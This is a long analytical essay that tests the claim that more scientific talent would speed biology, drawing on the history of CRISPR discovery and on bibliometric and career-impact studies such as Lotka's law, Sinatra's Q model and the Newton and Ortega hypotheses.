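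By then two other groups in France were also linking spacers to viruses. Gilles Vergnaud led a laboratory for the French Ministry of Defense, which wanted to trace the source of any biological attack. His group had 61 samples of plague bacteria from an outbreak in Vietnam in the 1960s. His colleague Christine Pourcel found that the samples differed only in the CRISPR region, where some had gained new spacers, many of them from a virus. Four journals rejected their paper before it appeared in March 2005. Alexander Bolotin published a third paper linking spacers to viruses later that year, also after a rejection. His team also found the gene for a large protein that looked able to cut DNA, now called Cas9.

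The 2005 papers drew little attention when they were published. Ishino and colleagues call them "grossly underappreciated" and cite the historian Michel Morange, who suggested that experimental molecular biologists dominated the field and took less notice of microbiologists and evolutionists. A faster journal would have made the idea public in early 2004, but it's less certain that many people would have acted on it.

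### From immune system to programmable cutter

The people who did act worked for a yogurt company. Viruses often ruin factory cultures of *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium that turns milk into yogurt and cheese. Philippe Horvath, whose employer in France later became part of the Danish firm Danisco, heard about CRISPR at a conference in 2002. By late 2004, before Mojica's paper appeared, he had noticed that spacers correlated with resistance to viruses.

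To test this, Horvath, Rodolphe Barrangou, Sylvain Moineau and their colleagues exposed bacteria to two viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of the viruses' DNA to their CRISPR regions. A few viruses could still infect these bacteria, and each had a single-letter change in the stretch of DNA that a spacer matched. Bacteria without a working *cas9* gene lost their resistance. When the team published its results in March 2007, biologists learned what CRISPR was for. This step required an experiment and a company with a reason to pay for it.

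John van der Oost's group in the Netherlands showed in 2008 how bacteria use their spacers. A cell copies the spacers into short pieces of RNA, which guide Cas proteins to any matching sequence. The group then designed spacers to match a virus and put them into *E. coli*, which made the bacteria resistant to it. Van der Oost's funder allowed him to pay for the work with a grant for a different project.

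It was still unclear whether the guides targeted the virus's DNA or the RNA copies that cells make from it. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer, in Illinois, settled the question in late 2008. They took a plasmid that CRISPR normally blocked and inserted into its target gene a piece of DNA whose RNA copy cuts itself out. The plasmid's DNA no longer matched the spacer, but its RNA still did after the cut. The plasmid got past the defense, so the system had to be recognizing DNA.

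That result made CRISPR a potential tool, because anyone who could design a short RNA could in principle choose where to cut. Marraffini and Sontheimer pointed out in their paper that this could be very useful outside bacteria. They also filed a patent application for editing in cells like ours, but they had no experiment to support it and eventually abandoned it. They briefly considered rebuilding their system in a test tube, but it had nine *cas* genes and nobody understood it well enough.

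These dates don't fit Amodei's claim that people took 25 years to realize CRISPR could edit genes. The idea appeared in print 21 months after the Danisco paper. In 2006, when the immune function was still a hypothesis, Eugene Koonin and his colleagues had already suggested a more limited use, that biologists might switch off genes with CRISPR in organisms that had their own Cas proteins.

Researchers first had to work out more of the mechanism. In 2010 Moineau's group got lucky with a strain in which the defense worked so slowly that they could catch DNA just after it was cut. They found that Cas9 cuts both strands at a precise position. Meanwhile, Emmanuelle Charpentier, working in Vienna and then in Umeå, Sweden, was looking for small RNAs in the disease-causing bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*. A computer search had pointed her to a region near CRISPR, but she had no good way to follow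 it up until 2007, when she met Jörg Vogel, who was using new sequencing machines to catalog all the RNA in a cell.

The third most abundant kind of RNA in the bacterium was a previously unknown one from that region. Charpentier and Vogel's teams reported in 2011 that this RNA, called tracrRNA, pairs with the guide RNA, which cannot mature without it. Later work showed that Cas9 also needs tracrRNA to cut. Without sequencing machines, even a cleverer microbiologist would have struggled to find tracrRNA much sooner.

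### Two teams with a test tube

Virginijus Siksnys, a biochemist in Vilnius, Lithuania, had spent two decades studying bacterial enzymes that cut DNA at fixed sequences. The Danisco paper revived his interest in how bacteria resist foreign DNA. His team moved the whole CRISPR region of the yogurt bacterium into *E. coli*, where it worked. Gasiunas, Barrangou and colleagues (*Cas9–crRNA ribonucleoprotein complex mediates specific DNA cleavage for adaptive immunity in bacteria*, 2012) then reported purifying Cas9 with its guide RNA and using it to cut DNA in a test tube. They could choose where Cas9 cut by changing the guide.

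Charpentier was by then working with Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley specialist in RNA structure whom she had met at a conference in Puerto Rico in March 2011. ASBMB Today's *From bacterial immunity to scientific revolution* reports that none of the researchers recalled any extraordinary roadblocks. They knew they had competitors, and toward the end they worked almost around the clock by passing results between Europe and California. They too showed that they could choose where Cas9 cut by choosing its guide, and they joined the guide and tracrRNA into a single molecule, which reduced the tool to one protein and one RNA.

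Siksnys submitted his paper first, to *Cell* on April 6, 2012, and *Cell* rejected it six days later without review. In May he sent a shorter version to another journal, which published it online on September 4. Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs to *Science* on June 8, and it was online by June 28. If they had never done the experiment, other biologists would have read about programmable cutting roughly ten weeks later, though without the single-guide RNA. Charpentier's earlier work on tracrRNA had no obvious rival and would have been harder to replace.

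### Editing human cells

In *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas*, Morange describes CRISPR editing as the result of an "explosive encounter" between two research programs. Microbiologists had worked out the CRISPR immune system. Other biologists had been trying to edit genes since the 1980s, and in the mid-1990s they learned that cutting both strands of DNA at a chosen place makes editing far more efficient. When the cell repairs the break, it may disable the gene or copy in a new sequence that the researcher supplies.

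Researchers already had two ways of making such cuts. Zinc-finger nucleases had corrected a disease mutation in a human cell line by 2005, and TALEs, a family of proteins that biologists decoded in 2009, were easier to work with. Both required a new protein for every target, while CRISPR needed only a new piece of RNA. Researchers did not yet know whether a bacterial system would work in human cells, whose genomes are about a thousand times larger than those of bacteria and tightly packed inside a nucleus. Some experts still doubted it in September 2012.

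Feng Zhang, the former optogenetics student, had already worked with George Church and Paola Arlotta to adapt TALEs for mammalian cells. According to Lander, Zhang heard a talk about CRISPR in February 2011, flew to a conference in Miami the next day and stayed in his hotel room reading everything published on it. By April he had produced a weak effect in human cells, and he spent another year improving it. The yogurt bacterium's Cas9 clumped in one part of the nucleus, so he tried the *S. pyogenes* version, which spread out better. He also tested several forms of tracrRNA to find one that lasted.

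Zhang submitted his paper on October 5, 2012. Church, who knew about Zhang's work and had read Charpentier and Doudna's paper, submitted his on October 26. *Science* published both in January 2013. Three more papers came out later that month. *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells* (Jinek, East and colleagues, 2013), from Doudna's laboratory, reported cutting at one site. Jin-Soo Kim's team in Seoul reported cutting at two, and Keith Joung's team at Harvard edited zebrafish.

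Doudna's and Kim's teams cut DNA inefficiently because their guides left out a hairpin at the end of tracrRNA, while Zhang and Church had independently found that a longer guide worked much better. A laboratory that didn't know this might have needed a few more months. But Church was only three weeks behind Zhang, so losing just one of them would have delayed efficient editing very little.

### The dispute over credit

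Lander's essay caused a dispute as soon as *Cell* published it in January 2016. Vence reported in *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* that the essay did not disclose a potential conflict of interest, although the Broad Institute shared ownership of patents then under official review. Doudna called the account "factually incorrect" and wrote that Lander had not checked his description of her laboratory and its dealings with other researchers.

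Lander's conflict of interest matters most in his account of the year and a half before Zhang's paper. If Zhang had a robust system by mid-2012, as Lander writes, he was on course to edit human cells whether or not anyone published the test-tube experiments. If he relied heavily on Charpentier and Doudna's paper, their contribution was larger and harder to replace. Lander's version helps the Broad, because the two institutions were fighting over the use of CRISPR in human and other complex cells. The order in which papers were submitted and published is more certain.

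Lander also gives little-known researchers a lot of space, which seems fair to them but makes Berkeley's share look smaller. The Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* has a similar slant. It correctly notes that Charpentier and Doudna submitted after Siksnys, a detail that helps the Broad's case. Church had a different complaint. In Grant's *Credit for CRISPR*, an interview from around the same time, he objected to news reports that named only Doudna, Charpentier and Zhang. The 2018 Kavli Prize went to Charpentier, Doudna and Siksnys, and the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Charpentier and Doudna alone. As with optogenetics, a count based on Nobel Prizes would leave out important contributors, including Zhang, Church and Siksnys.

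### How much of the 25 years was avoidable

| Years | What was missing | Avoidable delay (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–95 | DNA sequences to compare | Very little |
| 1995–2003 | Virus sequences; people looking at the repeats | Two or three years |
| 2003–05 | A journal willing to publish | About one year |
| 2005–07 | Proof in living bacteria | Very little |
| 2007–12 | Knowledge of how Cas9 works | One or two years |
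| 2012–13 | A version that works in human cells | Months |

The avoidable delays add up to roughly four to six years. The largest was in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Mojica was one of very few people who cared about the repeats. He needed only a few dozen matches to see the pattern in 2003, so a smaller database might have been enough. A larger group repeating the search every few months would have noticed the pattern sooner.

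Progress after 2007 could also have been somewhat faster. Siksnys's team purified Cas9 from *E. coli* that carried the whole CRISPR region, including the gene for tracrRNA, so the cells could supply that molecule whether or not anyone knew about it. A well-staffed biochemistry laboratory might have done the same in 2009 or 2010. To make Cas9 work in human cells, someone would still have had to identify tracrRNA.

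If every breakthrough that now takes 25 years took 20, biology would move about a quarter faster, far short of tenfold. Amodei could fairly reply that this assumes the missing data could not have arrived sooner. The databases filled up because engineers and chemists made sequencing cheaper, and more talent in that field would have produced the virus sequences sooner too. But this reply moves the argument to sequencing, where progress also took a great deal of money and machinery.

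### Who the talent was and when it arrived

Lander names about a dozen main contributors, who worked in twelve cities in nine countries. Several did their most important work near the start of their careers. Almost none of the people responsible for the steps up to 2008 had made an earlier breakthrough, and some worked in places where most people would not have expected major advances in genetics, including Alicante, a defense laboratory and a yogurt company.

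The contributors who already had notable records mostly became important at the end. Doudna had worked out the structures of catalytic RNAs before Jillian Banfield, a Berkeley colleague, told her about CRISPR in about 2006. Church had been developing ways to read and write DNA since he was a student of Walter Gilbert. Zhang had worked on optogenetics and TALEs. Their skill is hard to doubt. Within days of hearing about CRISPR, Zhang in particular saw what it could do, and he started working with it in human cells more than a year before most of his competitors.

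But they did their best-known CRISPR work when its value was becoming obvious to other strong laboratories too, so losing any one of them would have delayed the field by weeks or months. Losing all of them would have delayed it much longer, perhaps by years, because few other groups combined the necessary skills. Amodei's claim is about adding talent, and a sixth excellent team in late 2012 would have sped up progress very little.

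An extra researcher would have helped far more around 1998, working on the repeats with Mojica. That person would have needed patience and an interest in an unfashionable problem, but probably not exceptional brilliance, since the decisive search used a word processor and a free program. Lander suggests that out-of-the-way places may have given people more freedom to study such problems, but less help in getting past skeptical journals. In the 1990s even Ishino, who had found the repeats, preferred to work on enzymes. Whether more talent would have sped up CRISPR therefore depends a lot on where the additional people would have gone.

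## Counts of papers, citations and prizes

Databases of scientific papers give a fairer picture of how unequal scientific output is than case histories, which cover a few dozen people, nearly all of them successful. The databases cover millions of people, including those who never discovered anything important. But they mostly count papers and citations, and very few papers contain a breakthrough.

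### How many papers each scientist writes

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The table applies the law to a larger profession, assuming that nobody writes more than 100 papers and that each paper has one author.

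| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 to 9 | 2,900 | 13,300 |
| 10 to 100 | 950 | 23,600 |
| Total | 16,350 | 51,900 |

About 6% of these authors write 45% of the papers, while 61% write only one.

Counts in biomedical research are often even more lopsided. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of work on fatty liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit to Lotka's law, yet more than 85% of the authors had a single paper. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* counted 14,660 authors, of whom 2.1% had three or more papers and contributed to 24% of all the papers. Under Lotka's law, 24% of authors would have three or more papers.

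Counting papers within a narrow topic exaggerates the inequality, because someone with one paper on online consultations may have fifty on other subjects. *A global perspective on social stratification in science* (Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Larivière, 2024) found that 33% of 8.2 million authors across all fields had only one paper.

### Shockley's model

William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed an explanation for such differences in 1957. Nintil, a blog that has reviewed much of this literature, reports that he counted papers and patents at two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Output per person was log-normally distributed, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people produced little, and a few produced far more.

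Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities:

- thinking of a good problem;
- working on it effectively;
- recognizing a worthwhile result;
- knowing when to stop and write it up;
- writing well enough;
- learning from criticism;
- having the determination to submit the paper;
- persisting with the changes a journal asks for.

He assumed that a scientist's output depends on the product of these abilities, because weakness in any one holds back the whole project. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would then produce 1.5⁸, or about 25, times as much. The model also accounts for the log-normal shape, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of several independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve.

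If Shockley was right, someone 10% better at everything on his list would produce about twice as much. But a large increase in output requires broad improvement. A 50% gain in one ability raises output by 50%, and a 50% gain in three raises it about 3.4-fold. At least two items on the list, determination and persistence, have more to do with character than with intelligence. Improving reasoning alone would therefore produce only part of the 25-fold difference.

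The model also explains why very productive people are rare. If one person in six is 50% better than average at any given ability, and the abilities are unrelated, only about one person in 1.7 million would be that good at all eight. If the abilities tend to go together, as seems likely, there would be many more such people.

A log-normal distribution is consistent with Shockley's explanation but isn't strong evidence for it. The eight factors could just as well include money, equipment, good students and a famous supervisor, and the arithmetic would be the same. Cumulative advantage can also produce very unequal output among people of similar ability.

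### Who writes the most-cited papers

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) is one of the largest counts. It covers the about 15.2 million authors in Scopus, a database of scientific literature, who published between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, or 1%, published something in every one of those 16 years. This group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

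The 87% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds that a few people do most of the important work, because team size could account for much of it. A paper counts toward the figure if any one of its authors belonged to the core, even if the others did all the work. Core members averaged 123 papers each and everyone else about five, so the core held roughly a fifth of all the places on author lists. If authors were assigned to papers at random, a paper with ten authors would include at least one core member about 89% of the time. Many of the most-cited papers in biology and medicine, such as those on genomes and clinical trials, have ten authors or more.

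The comparison group also includes many people who never sought a research career. About 58% of the 15 million published in only one year. Ioannidis and colleagues note that many authors outside the core may have been trainees or support staff, and that childbirth or a loss of funding can interrupt a career. The definition excludes everyone who started publishing after 1996 or stopped before 2011, however good they were.

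Publishing every year may also reflect a scientist's position more than talent. In the core, 3,269 people published at least ten papers every year for 16 years, and they probably needed a large group or many collaborators to do so. Medical researchers made up 33% of the core and 21% of other authors, while biologists made up 4.8% and 6.0%. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that long-term grants and expensive equipment might explain why some fields have more continuous publishers, but they did not test this.

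Citations have become more concentrated since the late 1990s. Mathias Wullum Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen studied about 4 million authors in 118 natural and medical disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most-cited 1% had 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. But *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) notes that these elite scientists did not become more productive under fractional counting, which gives each author of a five-author paper a fifth of the credit. Their papers also did not have more impact on average.

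Collaboration is the most likely explanation for the rise from 14% to 21%. A scientist who moves from working alone to working in teams of five can appear on five times as many papers for the same fractional credit. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* lists larger teams as one possible cause, along with big data and better measurements, but says more research is needed to establish the link. If collaboration is the main cause, the rise is poor evidence that the best scientists are pulling further ahead in ability.

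Differences in age also make citation counts hard to compare. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar profiles to study leading universities, including Princeton and Cambridge. The less-cited half of the scientists accounted for only 3% of their university's citations. But a professor near retirement has had forty years to collect citations, compared with perhaps two for a recent graduate.

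Akbaritabar and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing people who had first published 15 to 20 years earlier. They sorted them into six classes using twelve measures of output, collaboration, mobility and citations. The top class in the natural sciences contained 19% of authors and contributed well under 80% on every measure they compared. In every field, the bottom class contained roughly a quarter of authors and contributed less than 5% on most measures. Output is very unequal among people at the same career stage, but less so than under the popular rule that 20% of people do 80% of the work.

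Papers differ less than scientists do. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* found that in three biomedical journals, including the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, the less-cited half of the articles received roughly 20% of the citations. This suggests that much of the inequality between scientists comes from how many papers they accumulate, although papers in the same journal have also passed a similar standard, which may make them more alike.

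The elites in these studies are also far larger than the group Amodei describes. One percent of 4 million authors is 40,000 people, while he means the few who make roughly one major discovery a year. Almost all of the 40,000 have never made a breakthrough, so citation counts can support his first observation only indirectly.

### Prizes

Prizes come closer to measuring breakthroughs. They also agree fairly well with citations, which is some evidence that citations measure more than popularity. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole found that physicists who won Nobel Prizes between 1955 and 1965 averaged 58 citations in 1961, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. Those who had yet to win averaged 62 and those who had already won 42, so the prize itself can't explain the difference.

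*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. It compared laureates who began publishing after 1960 with other scientists who started in the same discipline and year. In their first five years, the future laureates published almost twice as many papers as the other scientists and produced papers among the most-cited 1% in their field and year at more than six times the rate. A large gap remained after Li and colleagues excluded laureates who had published their prizewinning work in those five years.

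This early lead is better evidence for unusual ability than a lifetime total, because future laureates had it before they had much reputation of their own. But it doesn't rule out other early advantages. Many laureates trained under earlier laureates, who could offer them good problems and equipment from the start.

Prizes give much less support to Amodei's view that the same people often make major discoveries repeatedly. By 2025 only four people had won two Nobel Prizes in the sciences: Marie Curie, John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless. Nobody has won the prize in physiology or medicine twice. Committees may be reluctant to honor someone again, and they often take decades to recognize a discovery, so counting two-time winners surely underestimates the number of repeat discoverers. Showing that repeat discoverers are common in biology would still require a list of breakthroughs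 compiled without regard to who made them, which prizes do not provide.

### The Newton and Ortega hypotheses

Even if a few scientists receive most of the citations and prizes, they might depend on everyone else's work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre men. Sociologists call the view that breakthroughs depend on many modest contributions the Ortega hypothesis, although Ortega also thought that geniuses supplied the framework for this work. The opposing view is that a few outstanding scientists drive progress and mostly build on each other's work. It is called the Newton hypothesis, after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Amodei's argument depends on something close to the Newton hypothesis.

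The Coles tested the two views in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to Nintil, 60% of the citations went to physicists in nine leading departments, which had 21% of the profession. Physicists with at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the citations. Less important papers also relied heavily on the work of eminent scientists.

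The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train far fewer people, perhaps half as many, without slowing down. They acknowledged that 15 to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that other people could easily have done that work, whereas someone like Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, would be hard to replace.

Citations don't show whether others could have done the same work, which is the question that matters. In biology, fame is often a poor guide to how hard a researcher would be to replace. Sanger was as eminent as anyone but had close rivals in DNA sequencing, while the little-known Mojica had almost none when he began studying the CRISPR repeats.

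In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test that included biology. They took the papers published in 2003 in about 6,600 journals, including 248,812 in the life sciences, which together made 3.8 million references to earlier papers in the database. They ranked both the citing and the cited papers by citations received. Under the Ortega hypothesis, top and ordinary papers should cite middling work equally often, whereas under the Newton hypothesis, top papers should cite earlier top papers more often than ordinary papers do.

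The results favored the Newton hypothesis in every field, and most strongly in the life and health sciences. More than 20% of all references in the life sciences went to papers in the most-cited 1%, and the proportion was higher among references in top papers. To check whether researchers were citing papers just because they were already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have collected many citations, and found nearly the same pattern.

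That check rules out copying from a list of famous papers, but researchers in 2003 still knew which laboratories and journals were famous. A crowded topic could also produce the same pattern, because its papers cite the same few earlier papers and then receive many citations from one another. Bornmann and colleagues also found that a notable share of top papers' references were to middling work, and they could not tell whether the top papers would have been possible without it.

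MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, had already rejected this approach. They considered the data faulty and the results "artifactual", and wanted governments to suspend any policy based on them. Their main objection was that reference lists leave out much of what influenced a paper. If a paper draws on ten earlier ones, a later researcher may cite only that paper, so the ten get no credit.

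In Nintil's view, modern papers omit far fewer of their influences than the MacRobertses believed, and citing them all might concentrate citations even more among the elite. For example, biologists use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, all the time without citing its inventors.

However, citation counts in biology also leave out important routine work. Mojica, for example, could link CRISPR to viruses only once other laboratories had put enough virus sequences into public databases. Most of that sequencing was routine, and a paper that uses a whole database rarely cites everyone who contributed to it. In this respect, the discovery behind Amodei's own main example fits the Ortega hypothesis, but citation counts would largely miss that. The Newton hypothesis is probably more accurate about where biologists get their ideas and methods than about where they get their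 data.

### What happened when physics hired more people

Studies of who cites whom describe a profession at its existing size. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, later examined what happened when the size changed. American physics departments hired many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then sharply cut back. Cole and Meyer counted the physicists whom PhD-granting departments hired each year from 1963 to 1975 and checked whether anyone cited their work within three years.

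Cole and Meyer found that the proportion of new physicists with cited work stayed roughly constant as hiring rose. They concluded that the number of physicists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter. The historian Derek Price had argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number, in which case the proportion should have fallen. Cole and Meyer also wrote that their data did not support the suggestion, which Cole himself had made in 1972, that science could shrink without slowing down.

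The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to add researchers, but a single citation is a low bar. Of those hired from 1963 to 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years in the data Cole and Meyer used, and only 25% received five or more in any of the periods they examined. A larger profession also writes more papers that cite other work, so the total number of citations rises even if the new work adds little.

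The later fall in hiring is more puzzling. With fewer jobs to fill, departments should have been able to choose better people, which should have raised the proportion with cited work. Perhaps departments couldn't tell in advance who would do well, or perhaps the poor job market drove talented students into other careers. If departments couldn't tell, it would be harder to speed up science by selecting gifted people.

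Cole and Meyer's finding is also about ordinary contributors, while Amodei's claim is about exceptional ones. The proportion of physicists with at least one citation could have stayed constant whether the extra hiring doubled the number of great physicists or added none. The concentration of citations also can't show whether extra researchers made new breakthroughs or only raced each other to the same ones, because the top 1% could keep the same share in either case.

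## Career statistics: skill, luck or accumulated advantage

Amodei takes repeated discoveries as a sign of skill, but some researchers would make two by luck alone, so it helps to work out how many.

Suppose 100,000 researchers each get two tries at a breakthrough, and every try has a 1% chance of success. Together they make about 2,000 breakthroughs, and about 10 people (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) succeed twice. Now suppose 1,000 of them have a 30% chance on each try, while everyone else has a 0.7% chance. The total hardly changes, but about 95 people succeed twice, including 90 of the 1,000 with the higher chance.

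A large number of repeaters therefore shows that people's chances differ, but not why. The favored thousand might be cleverer, or they might have better laboratories. Everyone might even have started with the same chance. Suppose it is 1% on the first try. Success then attracts money and staff, which raise the chance on the second try to 9.5%, while failure lowers it to 0.9%. About 95 people again succeed twice.

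| Cause of success | Chance on first try | Chance on second try | Breakthroughs | People with two | Extra breakthroughs from 1,000 newcomers as able as the repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck only | 1% | 1% | 2,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Lasting differences in ability | 30% for 1,000 people, 0.7% for the rest | Same as first | 1,986 | 95 | 600 |
| Success breeds success | 1% | 9.5% after success, 0.9% after failure | 1,986 | 95 | 20 |

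Amodei's argument depends on something like the middle row being true. If earlier success causes later success, scientists who succeed repeatedly are no more able than anyone else, and recruiting more people like them adds very little.

The Nobel Prizes offer rough evidence that luck alone is a poor explanation for scientific success. More than 600 people have won one in the sciences, and four of them have won twice. If the prizes had gone at random to a pool of a million scientists, the expected number of double winners would be about 0.2. Distinguishing lasting differences between scientists from accumulated advantages is much harder, and requires studying either long careers or events that change people's fortunes without changing their ability.

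### The Q model

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. It measures a paper's impact, c, by the citations the paper receives in its first ten years, and treats that number as a product:

c = Q × p

Here p is the project's potential, which every scientist draws at random from the same distribution. Q is a personal factor that multiplies p and stays the same throughout a scientist's career.

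Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c = log Q + log p. Luck averages out over many papers, so one can estimate log Q by averaging log c over a scientist's papers and subtracting the field's average log p. In the physics data, this means dividing the geometric mean of a scientist's citation counts by about 2.5. A single very highly cited paper barely changes the geometric mean. A physicist whose papers typically get 25 citations has a Q of about 10, and one whose papers typically get three has a Q of about 1.2.

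Sinatra and colleagues mainly studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. Each physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, a pattern they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in their first 20 years, but only because they wrote most of their papers then. The rule also held in six other fields, including biology and neuroscience.

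Sinatra and colleagues tested whether success is entirely luck, as random timing might suggest. In their model, all papers draw their citations from the same distribution, so scientists differ only in how many papers they write. The model did not fit the data, because physicists with the biggest hits also tended to do well with their other papers.

Q was also stable over a career. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the team estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of their work. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is evidence against a simple form of cumulative advantage, in which growing fame brings a scientist's later papers more citations than the earlier ones.

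For a single paper, luck matters much more than Q. The variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21, so Q accounted for only about 18% of the variation. But luck mostly averages out over a career. By these figures, Q would account for about 87% of the differences between physicists' averages over 30 papers.

Modest differences in Q also greatly change the odds of rare successes. A physicist in the top 1% has a Q about 2.9 times the typical value. If the model's bell curves still hold at the extremes, each of that physicist's papers is nearly 70 times as likely as a typical physicist's to be among the most-cited 1 in 10,000. If Q reflects ability, this is the strongest support for Amodei in the career statistics.

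Luck may matter less in other fields than in physics. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to films, music, books and 14 scientific fields, including biology. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in every field, compared with 82% among the 2,887 physicists. The gap may be due to the samples, because everyone in the physics sample had worked in research for at least 20 years, and excluding people who left early probably makes the remaining scientists look more alike.

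Q also measures consistency, which is different from making breakthroughs. Janosov and colleagues give the example of Michael Curtiz, the director of *Casablanca*, who has a Q of only 4.8 because none of his other films came close to its popularity. Christopher Nolan's is over 1,700. In science, adding one paper with 3,000 citations to twenty papers with three each would raise the author's Q by only about 40%, so a biologist who made one great discovery and otherwise wrote obscure papers would have an ordinary Q.

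### What Q might really measure

Sinatra and colleagues call Q an ability, but they acknowledge that it could depend on a scientist's education, institution, field or publishing habits, which would not change the mathematics of their model. They looked for a simple explanation of Q in career length, decade, collaborators and discipline, and did not find one.

M. V. Simkin, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has been the model's most persistent critic. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argued that Q probably measures skill at promotion. He pointed out that Goodreads readers rate popular books hardly any higher than obscure ones, with a correlation of 0.02. For films, the correlation between popularity and critics' scores is 0.15. He also cited a 1920s experiment in which a Cambridge lecturer asked students to judge 13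 poems without the poets' names, and the famous poets did worse than the unknown ones.

These examples are a weak guide to science. People mostly rate books they chose to read, so an obscure novel may get high marks from the few readers it suits. Scientists who cite a paper have often tried to use its methods or results, so they are more likely to notice if it is wrong.

Simkin's comparison with Nobel Prizes is more relevant. He estimated that Sinatra's physics sample included 25 laureates, of whom five were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q. The physicist with the highest Q had not won. From this he calculated a correlation of only 0.19 between Q and winning. But five is far more than chance would produce, since 25 physicists picked at random from the sample would include 0.2 laureates on average.

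Simkin later revised his figure. His earlier method sorted scientists into winners and losers, which makes a correlation look small when winners are very rare. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel* (Simkin, 2021) instead assumes that the Nobel committee ranks all physicists by talent and rewards those at the top. Under that assumption, a correlation of about 0.65 between talent and Q best explains the laureates' positions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in Q associated with talent, about 42%. Simkin attributes the rest to things unrelated to achievement, such as marketing or chance.

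The 42% figure is accurate only if the committee judged talent perfectly. Any mistakes it made would lower the correlation and make talent look less important than it is. But committee members know who is famous, and if fame influenced them, the correlation is too high. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, also simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations went to papers at random. After that, authors mostly copied citations from recent papers, and were more likely to copy one if the scientist it credited already had many citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. With pure luck, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. The spread of citations between scientists was also similar to that in the physics data.

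This shows that stars can emerge without differences in talent. But every simulated scientist publishes all 25 papers at the start, so the simulation doesn't separate early from late career. If reputation worked this way, new papers should attract more citations as their authors become better known, but the physicists' Q stayed about the same. Simkin's process might still describe part of what happens, particularly if scientists gain their reputations very early.

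### Hot streaks and momentum

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that Q describes the differences between people well but can't account for how one person's success varies over time. A scientist's biggest hit can come at any point in a career, but the next-biggest hits tend to appear close to it in time.

Such clusters complicate the case for skill, because a scientist's intelligence is unlikely to rise for a few years and then fall back. A streak more likely reflects a good topic, a new tool or the right collaborators. Two discoveries within three years may both come from one good idea. Two successes more than twenty years apart, like Sanger's, are better evidence of something lasting.

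In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried to measure lasting advantage among programmers who publish packages, which are pieces of code that other programmers can build on. They counted how many other packages came to depend on each person's work within five years. As in science, programmers' most successful packages came at nearly random points in their careers, though slightly more often near the start.

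They then calculated how similar in impact two works by the same person were, depending on how far apart they came in that person's career. For works k places apart, they fitted the correlation r with the formula

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where ρ is less than one. A lasting personal factor makes even distant works similar, so it appears as the constant A. Momentum, such as the attention that follows a hit, fades as k grows and appears as Bρᵏ.

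In their main analysis of about 14,000 careers, A was 0.25, meaning that a lasting factor explained about a quarter of the variation in impact, not far from the 18% that Q explained in physics. However, the lasting factor accounted for only 19% of the connection between one work and the next, and momentum accounted for the rest.

The 19% estimate is fragile because Ibrahim and Zaki had no data on which packages depended on which between January 2020 and August 2022. They filled the gap with smooth estimates, which can look like momentum. When they left that period out, the lasting share rose to 100%, but it rose only to 35% in the half of the programmers they had set aside to check their results. Lasting differences between programmers clearly exist, but their size relative to momentum is uncertain.

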